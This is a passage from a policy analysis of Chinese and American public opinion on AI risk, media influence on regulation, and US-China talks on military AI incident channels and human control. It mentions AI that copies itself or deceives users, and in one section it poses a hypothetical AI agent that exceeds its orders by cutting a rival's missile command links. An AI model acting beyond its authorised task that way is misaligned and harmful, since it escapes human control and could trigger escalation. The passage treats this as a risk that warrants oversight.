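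More recent polls cover the general public. Tsinghua CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) asked 2,000 mainland adults online, in July and September 2025, how much each of 17 dangers threatened China. About 30% rated "uncontrolled" general or super AI a high or very high threat, and 34% said the same of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, compared with 25% for nuclear war. But uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth by average score, well below economic crisis and false information online.

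Americans polled in 2026 were gloomier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People can want an off switch without expecting to need it, so this figure doesn't show how many expect to need one. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, asked American adults to imagine that companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. Two-thirds said it was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity".

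### Why optimists may still be afraid

Someone who thinks AI has a 95% chance of making life much better and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could sincerely call AI beneficial overall and still want very strict rules. Many of the Chinese students seem to have thought this way, since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm and 85% wanted the government to regulate it. When they ranked the risks of AI itself, they put surveillance first most often, followed by existential risk.

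The Asterisk essay gives a historical reason for caution in interpreting Chinese optimism about AI. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost jobs in China's state sector, and officials presented the change as inevitable. Many people concluded that they had to adapt at once or lose everything, an attitude the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, which may reflect enthusiasm or fear of unemployment. The essay cites polling in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% thought it would replace jobs. Most polls do not distinguish enthusiasm for a technology from acceptance by people who feel they have no choice.

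Others may be calm because they trust the state. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government wouldn't allow harmful ones. In the Ipsos survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. An American and a Chinese parent could therefore have the same toy failure in mind but disagree about how likely it is.

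The Chinese and American publics seem more alike in their views on AI rules than in their feelings about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with about 2,000 each in China and the United States. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals that favoured either innovation or safety, government or company control, and national or international rules. These choices let them estimate how much each feature mattered.

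Both Chinese and American respondents preferred governments to companies. Americans clearly favoured safety over innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). That is too weak to establish that they preferred safety, but it doesn't show that they were indifferent to it. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. This Chinese preference seems at odds with the students' apparent support for cooperation, although people can want the two governments to work together and still want China to write its own rules.

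Chinese and American audiences agree most clearly about weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to killing without human control. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country.

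Respondents who saw more risk in AI tended to support its military use more, which surprised Jungherr and colleagues. They suggest that some of these respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. The correlation comes from all nine countries together, so it doesn't establish how people in China reason. But it is a reason not to assume that coverage of dangerous AI will make readers want less of it in their own army.

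### Who is to blame

Chinese respondents worried more about the United States than about AI. In the Tsinghua CISS survey, 60% rated US-China strategic competition a high or very high threat, and 44% said the same of foreign efforts to cut China off from technology. About 79% thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, while 13% thought it wanted healthy competition. Someone with these views has good reason to distrust an American proposal to slow AI down, even if they fear uncontrolled AI.

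Many Americans are also suspicious of China. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by the think tank American Compass, 70% said the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so helping one can help the other. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

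Americans can distrust China and still want an agreement with it. In two 2023 polls that Corvino and Li cite, 59% of Americans supported a deal with China to ban AI in drone warfare, but 71% disapproved of Nvidia selling China its high-performance chips. None of these surveys asked people in both countries who was most likely to cause an AI disaster, so their answers about rivalry are only indirect evidence of whom they would blame.

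Dong Ting, who helped write the Tsinghua survey report, thinks such disputes are unavoidable. Dong argues that scientists can measure a nuclear bomb's blast and radiation, but nobody can get everyone to agree on whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or superintelligence. Governments and companies therefore tend to choose a story about risk first, Dong says, and then look for technical threats that fit it. Dong applies this to China as well as the West, and says the Chinese slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

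Dong's argument explains why Global Times and Amodei can discuss the same danger and recommend opposite policies. It also implies that each side will treat the other's warnings as attempts to gain an advantage. It can't establish which warnings are true, but researchers can test whether a particular model copies itself or deceives its users, regardless of who benefits from the result.

Dong recommends that governments stop looking for one agreed account of AI risk and instead judge different systems of rules by how well they work in practice. That could work for chatbots, where one country can learn from another's mistakes, but it is much less suitable for an accident that could start a war, since both countries would suffer from the worse system.

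### Does coverage shape belief?

The differences between the two publics don't prove that their media caused them. Chinese consumers also have more direct experience of useful AI, from driverless taxis to medical chatbots, and many have seen technology improve their lives quickly. That experience may make them less afraid, and so may censorship. The New York Times reports that censors remove some bad news, including posts about crashes of self-driving cars.

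An experiment can separate these explanations better than a poll. Tsinghua CISS's 2025 survey included an experiment on news about US-China trade. Some respondents read positive, negative or neutral reports before rating the United States out of 100, while a control group read nothing.

| Reports read | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| None | 40.67 |
| Positive | 48.05 |
| Neutral | 49.82 |
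| Negative | 35.27 |

Negative reports lowered the rating by about five points, so coverage can change what Chinese readers say about the United States, at least immediately. But neutral reports raised it slightly more than positive ones, which tone alone can't explain. The control group was also less willing to study, work or live in the United States than any other group, including people who had just read bad news about it. Because the results are so uneven, some of the differences may be due to chance or to details of the articles.

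The experiment leaves the larger question open because its articles were about trade. Most people already have opinions about American tariffs, but many have never considered whether an AI could copy itself. News about an unfamiliar danger might influence them more, or they might forget it by the next day.

A better experiment would give Chinese and American readers matching articles about the ship incident. One version would blame the chatbot, another the analyst and a third the US military. Researchers would then ask readers who was responsible, how likely a similar accident was in their own country's military, and what both governments should do. They would repeat the questions a month later. This would test how framing affects all three kinds of understanding.

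Polls taken before and after a major event would also help. The Chinese surveys described here all predate September 2026, when the heads of American companies called for slower AI development and Chinese outlets argued about their motives. These surveys can't show whether that coverage made Chinese readers more afraid of AI or more suspicious of Americans.

### How debate reaches regulation

Media debate can affect policy even if most of the public ignores it, because officials and their advisers read it. Sheehan traced the ideas in finished Chinese regulations back to their sources, and describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" where scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracy that drafts the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between these layers.

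The best example of journalism changing a rule involves food couriers. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms set routes and deadlines that endangered couriers. The article drew on work by Chinese labour sociologists and caused a public outcry. According to Sheehan, the outcry led within a year to provisions on workers in the rules for recommendation algorithms. The final rules require companies to protect fair pay and adequate rest for workers scheduled by algorithms.

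But those rules began with the Party's own concerns. In December 2016 People's Daily rebuked the founder of the news app Toutiao, without naming the app, after he said it didn't need an editor-in-chief. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published articles attacking recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. One said the algorithms trapped readers in an "information cocoon", the phrase that Chinese military writers now use about decision-support software. The regulator punished Toutiao and later drafted general rules. The couriers' advocates got their provisions into a regulation that officials already wanted in order to control online content.

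Foreign ideas and company vocabulary can enter Chinese policy discussion in the same way. In February 2019 a user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama, and the video spread across the Chinese internet. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee announced changes to the civil code to ban such fabrication. Almost all early articles about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The technology company Tencent then popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder name for the technology, and regulators used that name in the title of their 2022 rules.

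Warnings about loss of control could follow a similar route. Chinese technology media would relay an American essay, scholars would discuss it, a technical committee would turn the idea into a test, and regulators would make the test compulsory. Parts of this route exist. Sheehan names Xue Lan, who spoke at Bernie Sanders's event in Washington, among the notable scholars in China's debate on AI rules. TC260's experts have written about AI that copies itself. But nobody has traced TC260's wording back to a particular article or debate, and its drafters could have read the American research directly.

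Journalists and scholars may also have less influence over policy on loss of control than they had in the couriers' case. The public could easily recognise and sympathise with injured couriers, whereas an AI that might escape control has no Chinese victims yet. Sheehan's method also overrepresents debates that influenced policy, because it starts with finished regulations and misses debates that led nowhere. When Sheehan wrote, Xi didn't appear to be managing AI rules closely, but Xi's 2026 speeches on loss of control may mean that the leadership now directs this subject more, leaving less for journalists and scholars to decide.

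American public opinion doesn't automatically become policy either. Almost two-thirds of Americans said in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and company-led rules, fits public preferences least, including those of Americans.

To show that Chinese coverage of catastrophic risk affects regulation, researchers would need successive drafts of a rule, records of expert meetings, or interviews with the people who wrote the rule. They would also need to study warnings that Chinese media covered widely but regulators ignored. Any effect on military AI would be harder still to study. Sheehan's examples are rules for public-facing technology, which civilian regulators publish in draft and scholars can openly criticise, so they are little help in judging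 whether a debate on WeChat, or even in PLA Daily, reaches the officers who decide what a Chinese weapon may do without human approval.

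## What does the coverage imply for US-China talks on military AI?

The US and Chinese governments already agree in public that people should control military AI. Telling each other about an AI accident would be much harder, because one government would have to admit a mistake and the other would have to believe it. In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for AI incidents, but two months later it was still unclear which incidents the channel covered and whether that included military ones.

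### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, not software that might warn a leader of an attack or recommend a response.

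Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor praised the two governments for starting to build institutions to deal with their mutual vulnerabilities. In August about 40 people, including Chinese officials and American business figures, met in Beijing for a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which brings together officials and non-officials. They wanted more cooperation in six areas, including AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

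US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026), American officials used the meeting to propose a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. The Washington summit seemed at first to have produced nothing formal on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) noted on 25 September. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing both a dialogue and an incident channel.

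### The November exchange

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. Ahead of Trump's trip to Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue there to share AI testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

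The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It is less clear whether officials held the promised dialogue. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (republished by Xiong, 2026), mentions neither a separate session on AI nor the incident channel. Xi asked for better communication about AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

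The next day Bessent announced something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of the agreement from one television interview:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

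These versions would permit different things. Suppose an officer approves an attack on an enemy's air defences, and software then picks each target without further human approval. The first version seems to forbid this, since choosing a target is a military decision. Under the second, it depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. The third allows it, because a person was involved in launching the operation.

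Even the strictest version of the promise requires only that humans be involved, which is weaker than requiring that they have control. Both governments could therefore keep it and still have accidents. People were involved in the strike on the school in Minab, and a human analyst wrote the false report about the Chinese ship with a chatbot's help.

The only public evidence for the agreement seems to be Bessent's description. Xinhua did not mention military decisions, and the White House does not appear to have published a text. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or he may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as a firmer commitment than it was.

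Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day, and the three declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists four areas of agreement in the declaration, and AI is not among them. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but gives no details. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks too, with no date or format. That dialogue could be a better place to discuss AI in nuclear command than talks led by a treasury secretary.

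### Two readouts of one summit

A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting. The table compares the passages on AI that Lonergan quotes from the two September readouts.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Talks | A new "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
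| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits, and preventing "misuse and abuse" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | No date |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | No mention |
| Human control | No mention | AI "must be kept under human control" |

The White House listed things the two governments would do, while Beijing stated a principle and said talks could continue. An American official could use the White House fact sheet to ask why a meeting had not happened by the end of November, but the Chinese text sets no deadline.

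The name given to AI in the talks also matters. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials kept saying "AI". Xinhua's English report from Shenzhen used "super intelligence" only for Trump's remarks. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix put the Chinese equivalent (超级智能) in quotation marks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). An official who takes the term in its usual sense could conclude that an "SI incident" excludes an ordinary chatbot misreading a ship's cargo.

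Chinese outlets gave the talks little space and usually placed them under trade. On 7 September, when journalists asked about a possible AI dialogue, Xinhua gave one sentence to the Foreign Ministry's reply that the two sides were in communication. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the New York meeting as part of economic and trade consultations. Three days later, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted the Commerce Ministry, which mentioned AI after tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. The ministry's "first" presumably meant the first under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks took place two years earlier.

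On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position on AI rules. The reporter said that China had favoured broad, multilateral rules while the United States wanted narrower safety warnings, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China still wanted the UN to play the main role and was willing to talk to Washington through an intergovernmental AI dialogue and other channels. The Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian outlet, printed the question, including its reference to a channel for AI emergencies. Xinhua's Japanese service printed only the answer, so its readers did not learn that such a channel was under discussion.

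Chinese officials may be playing down the channel because it fits poorly with their campaign for UN-centred rules. They may also regard it as unfinished. In November, Phoenix reported that Bessent hoped to build a channel for risk notifications with China, as though it did not yet exist. Chinese officials were also reluctant to discuss the dialogue's schedule. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson told them to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn.

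### Are military systems covered?

The published terms don't clearly include or exclude military systems. The original US proposal concerned national security incidents, which could easily involve an army. But the fact sheet refers only to "SI incidents", and Berkowitz notes that it doesn't specify how serious an incident must be or what each side would tell the other. Bessent later described warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, which sounds more like an AI company's agents hacking a bank than a drone hitting the wrong ship. Public statements also don't identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

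The choice of officials also suggests a civilian focus. Bessent runs the Treasury, and the Commerce Ministry speaks for China's side of the dialogue. China's specialists on military risk work elsewhere. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. A trade official who received an alert about a nuclear network would have to contact someone like Shen, or a general, before being able to respond effectively.

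CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) treats the military talks as separate in its headline. So for now it is safer to assume that the channel is for civilian AI incidents, and that someone would have to improvise to use it for a military accident.

### What the experts proposed

*Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, about two weeks before the September summit, presents American and Chinese proposals side by side. The proposals come from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who had both taken part in a Track 2 dialogue. Brookings has run the dialogue since 2019 with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which published the AI risk glossary.

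AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), another Reuters story, summarises the proposals. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao wants rules against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of machine independence.

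Both experts' proposals cover the most dangerous case, an AI attacking nuclear command without orders. As Reuters summarises them, neither would stop a person from ordering such an attack. That makes the rules easier to accept, because neither military would have to give up a cyber weapon, but it also makes an accident harder to explain. If both governments have promised that only a human can start an attack on a nuclear network, a government whose network is attacked has more reason to conclude that a human started it.

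Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Reuters describes the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue as informing official discussions, so they may still have some influence.

### Minutes to judge an accident

Both experts worry about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network (the sensors, computers and radio links that leaders use to detect an attack and send orders). The affected country's leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government intended the interference.

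Suppose an American AI agent is ordered to map Chinese military networks without disturbing them, but it cuts the links between a command centre and some of China's mobile missile launchers. Chinese officers see the links fail but don't know why. Chinese scholars in Yuan's survey already fear an American strike on those launchers, so a sudden loss of contact could look like the start of an attack. Jiang Tianjiao also warns that China's own defensive software might strike back automatically, and that American software might treat that response as the first attack.

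The Americans must first realise that their agent is responsible, which may take longer than the Chinese leaders have. The US military has said that it can't tell whether it used AI in particular airstrikes, so it would struggle to trace an agent's actions in a foreign network within minutes.

Next, someone in Washington has to authorise an admission, which would reveal a secret intelligence operation as well as a mistake. American leaders know that such secrets often leak, as the story of the Chinese ship did. That should make an early admission more attractive, but it could also frighten them, since a private apology to Beijing might be on television the next day. If the roles were reversed, Chinese leaders could expect their own press to stay silent under the 2025 rules on military information. They would worry less about embarrassment if they told Washington, but they would also have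 more hope of getting away with saying nothing.

In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A second hotline would have the same problem unless junior officers had permission to answer it.

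If the message arrives, Chinese leaders must decide whether to believe it, since an attacker would also claim that the attack was an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that they initially think an attack and an accident equally likely, and expect the Americans to apologize in 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks. An apology should then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%. If the apology comes with instructions for shutting the agent down, and they expect such a message in 90% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the estimate should fall to about 5%. A hotline therefore needs to carry evidence that an attacker would be unlikely to send, as well as an apology.

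Past coverage could make Chinese officials either more or less receptive to an American explanation that an incident was an AI accident. They have read many reports of American AI going wrong, and PLA Daily has told officers that models are opaque and make strange mistakes, so an accident would not sound absurd to them. But Global Times has also reported the complaint that the US military blames AI for its own failings. An official who shares that view might accept that the software malfunctioned and still hold American commanders responsible for letting it near a nuclear network.

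Finally, both governments would have to explain the incident to the public. Beijing could censor the news during the first hours, which would give its leaders time to check the American account before nationalists demanded retaliation. Censorship would be less useful afterwards, because Chinese readers would have heard for years about American AI accidents and never about a Chinese one. If the agent had been Chinese, an official admission would contradict much of what they had read, and a public denial would make Washington doubt any private admission.

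### Grounds for optimism

The two governments have more common ground for talks than their newspapers suggest. Both endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in 2024, and Xi repeated in Washington and Shenzhen the broader principle that humans should control AI. Bessent has said publicly that competition does not affect the agreement on military decisions. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalation. Chinese diplomats therefore raised this concern before ChatGPT was released, and before the concern became useful in the current argument over American AI.

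Chinese and American experts also share some vocabulary, including "human control", "miscalculation" and "escalation", and the Fudan and Brookings scholars could describe the same crisis in those terms. An incident channel requires only the kind of cooperation Shen Yi recommended after the ship incident, which doesn't involve sharing algorithms. Its users need to agree on what to say when a machine does something nobody ordered, but they can disagree about whether superintelligence could destroy humanity.

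China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited AI-directed strikes in the Iran war. He may have meant mainly that China must catch up, but a leadership that expects AI to direct more of the fighting has a practical reason to want a way to prevent accidents, whatever it thinks of American motives.

### Why an alert might never come

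The two governments may agree on wording but disagree about who needs to change. Chinese officials usually attribute dangerous military AI to other countries, most clearly in the Defence Ministry's warning about *The Terminator*. American officials do the same. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the agreement with Xi, and said the American lead was the best defence against cyberattacks using them. If each government thinks it needs the channel to hear about the other's accidents, neither will prepare to report its own.

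Both governments also lack practice at admitting such accidents publicly. By September the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab, and the PLA has disclosed no comparable accident. A private channel can work without public admissions, and may exist partly to avoid them. But officials who have never admitted an AI accident to their own citizens would be making their first admission to a rival during a crisis.

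Because the reporting threshold is undefined, an official who doesn't want to report an incident can decide that it was too small, or that it involved a weapon rather than "super intelligence". But if the threshold were too low, reports of minor software faults would fill the channel, and the other side might stop paying attention.

Putting AI into the trade talks also makes the AI dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objects to using AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, so a new dispute over chips could easily disrupt the dialogue. Beijing has suspended talks in anger before, including several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A crisis channel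 suspended in the same way would be unavailable when relations were bad, which is when it would be most needed.

The sceptics have the stronger case about what exists now, because there is no public evidence that either side has sent an alert, tested the line or told a duty officer when to use it. But the optimists are right that the missing parts are small and specific, and that the two governments wouldn't need to trust each other before adding them.

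### Lessons from the Cold War

Lonergan recommends judging the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The agreement's dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. Limiting weapons is the purpose of arms control, so it would be a mistake to call these measures a failure for not doing that.

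The United States and the Soviet Union tried several such measures, including a hotline they set up in 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. The explanation reached Soviet leaders early enough to help prevent a misunderstanding.

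A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for AI. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A country that noticed signs of interference with missile warning systems or their communications also had to report them if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could copy this second rule, so that Chinese officers whose communications links had failed would ask Washington what was happening instead of waiting for the United States to admit responsibility.

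A year later the two navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Their officers met every year to review incidents, and kept meeting even when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s. By then they had spent years complaining to each other without having to prove a point in public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) likewise recommends sustained contact among diplomatic, political and military experts to reduce nuclear risk.

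These measures had limits. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Moscow took five days to admit it, despite having had a hotline for two decades. In 1995, Russian radar crews briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. It is also hard to show how many crises the measures prevented, because we can't know what would have happened without them.

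An AI incident can be harder to explain than a collision at sea, where both captains know that it happened and roughly where. An AI agent in a computer network may leave its owner and its victim equally unsure what happened. Private companies also build many of the models, so a government may learn of a failure from the company or from the news. Cold War experience therefore supports regular contact and clear reporting duties more strongly than it supports the idea that an AI hotline would produce a quick and accurate answer.

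### Steps the two governments could take

A joint definition is the obvious place to start, but agreeing on all the terms could take years, as the Tsinghua glossary's very broad entry on loss of control suggests. A list of reportable events would be quicker. It could begin with two:

1. unexplained interference with a nuclear command or missile warning system;
2. an armed or cyber operation against the other country that no person ordered.

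Both describe what an officer can observe or quickly establish, and neither requires anyone to decide whether the software was "super intelligent" or had escaped control. The first should apply whether or not anyone suspects AI, because officers may not discover the cause in time. The list would leave out the false report on the Chinese ship, since people ordered that operation. A later version could include operations a government has begun based on AI-generated intelligence it now knows to be false.

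Jiang Tianjiao's hotline would be most useful if duty officers could send a few messages without asking their leaders. In Reuters' summary, one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" is the most practical message for the first minutes, because officers can send it truthfully before anyone knows the cause and without admitting fault. It would also be safe for a cautious Chinese officer to send. The two militaries should exchange test messages often, as Moscow and Washington did every hour, so that a call is routine and an unanswered one is immediately obvious.

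The two governments could also agree in advance on the outline of a public statement. It might give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped and when the next update will come, and leave out blame until both sides have investigated. Both governments would publish it in Chinese and English. A common translation would be an improvement, because the two September readouts differed, as did the Defence Ministry's Chinese and English texts in March.

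The convention that governments adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster is a precedent. It specifies what a country must tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and both China and the United States joined it. But reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI agreement might well end up with the same gap, and for the same reason.

An agreed statement would be hardest to use in China, because Xinhua would have to publish an account that left open whether the Party was responsible. Beijing could accept a shorter text, or publish only when news of the incident was already out. Even that would help if People's Daily and Global Times had to follow the text closely, as they would Xinhua's account of a disaster. The press controls that keep Chinese accidents out of the news could also keep out a false accusation. Washington has no such power over American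 newspapers, so it would have to persuade them with evidence.
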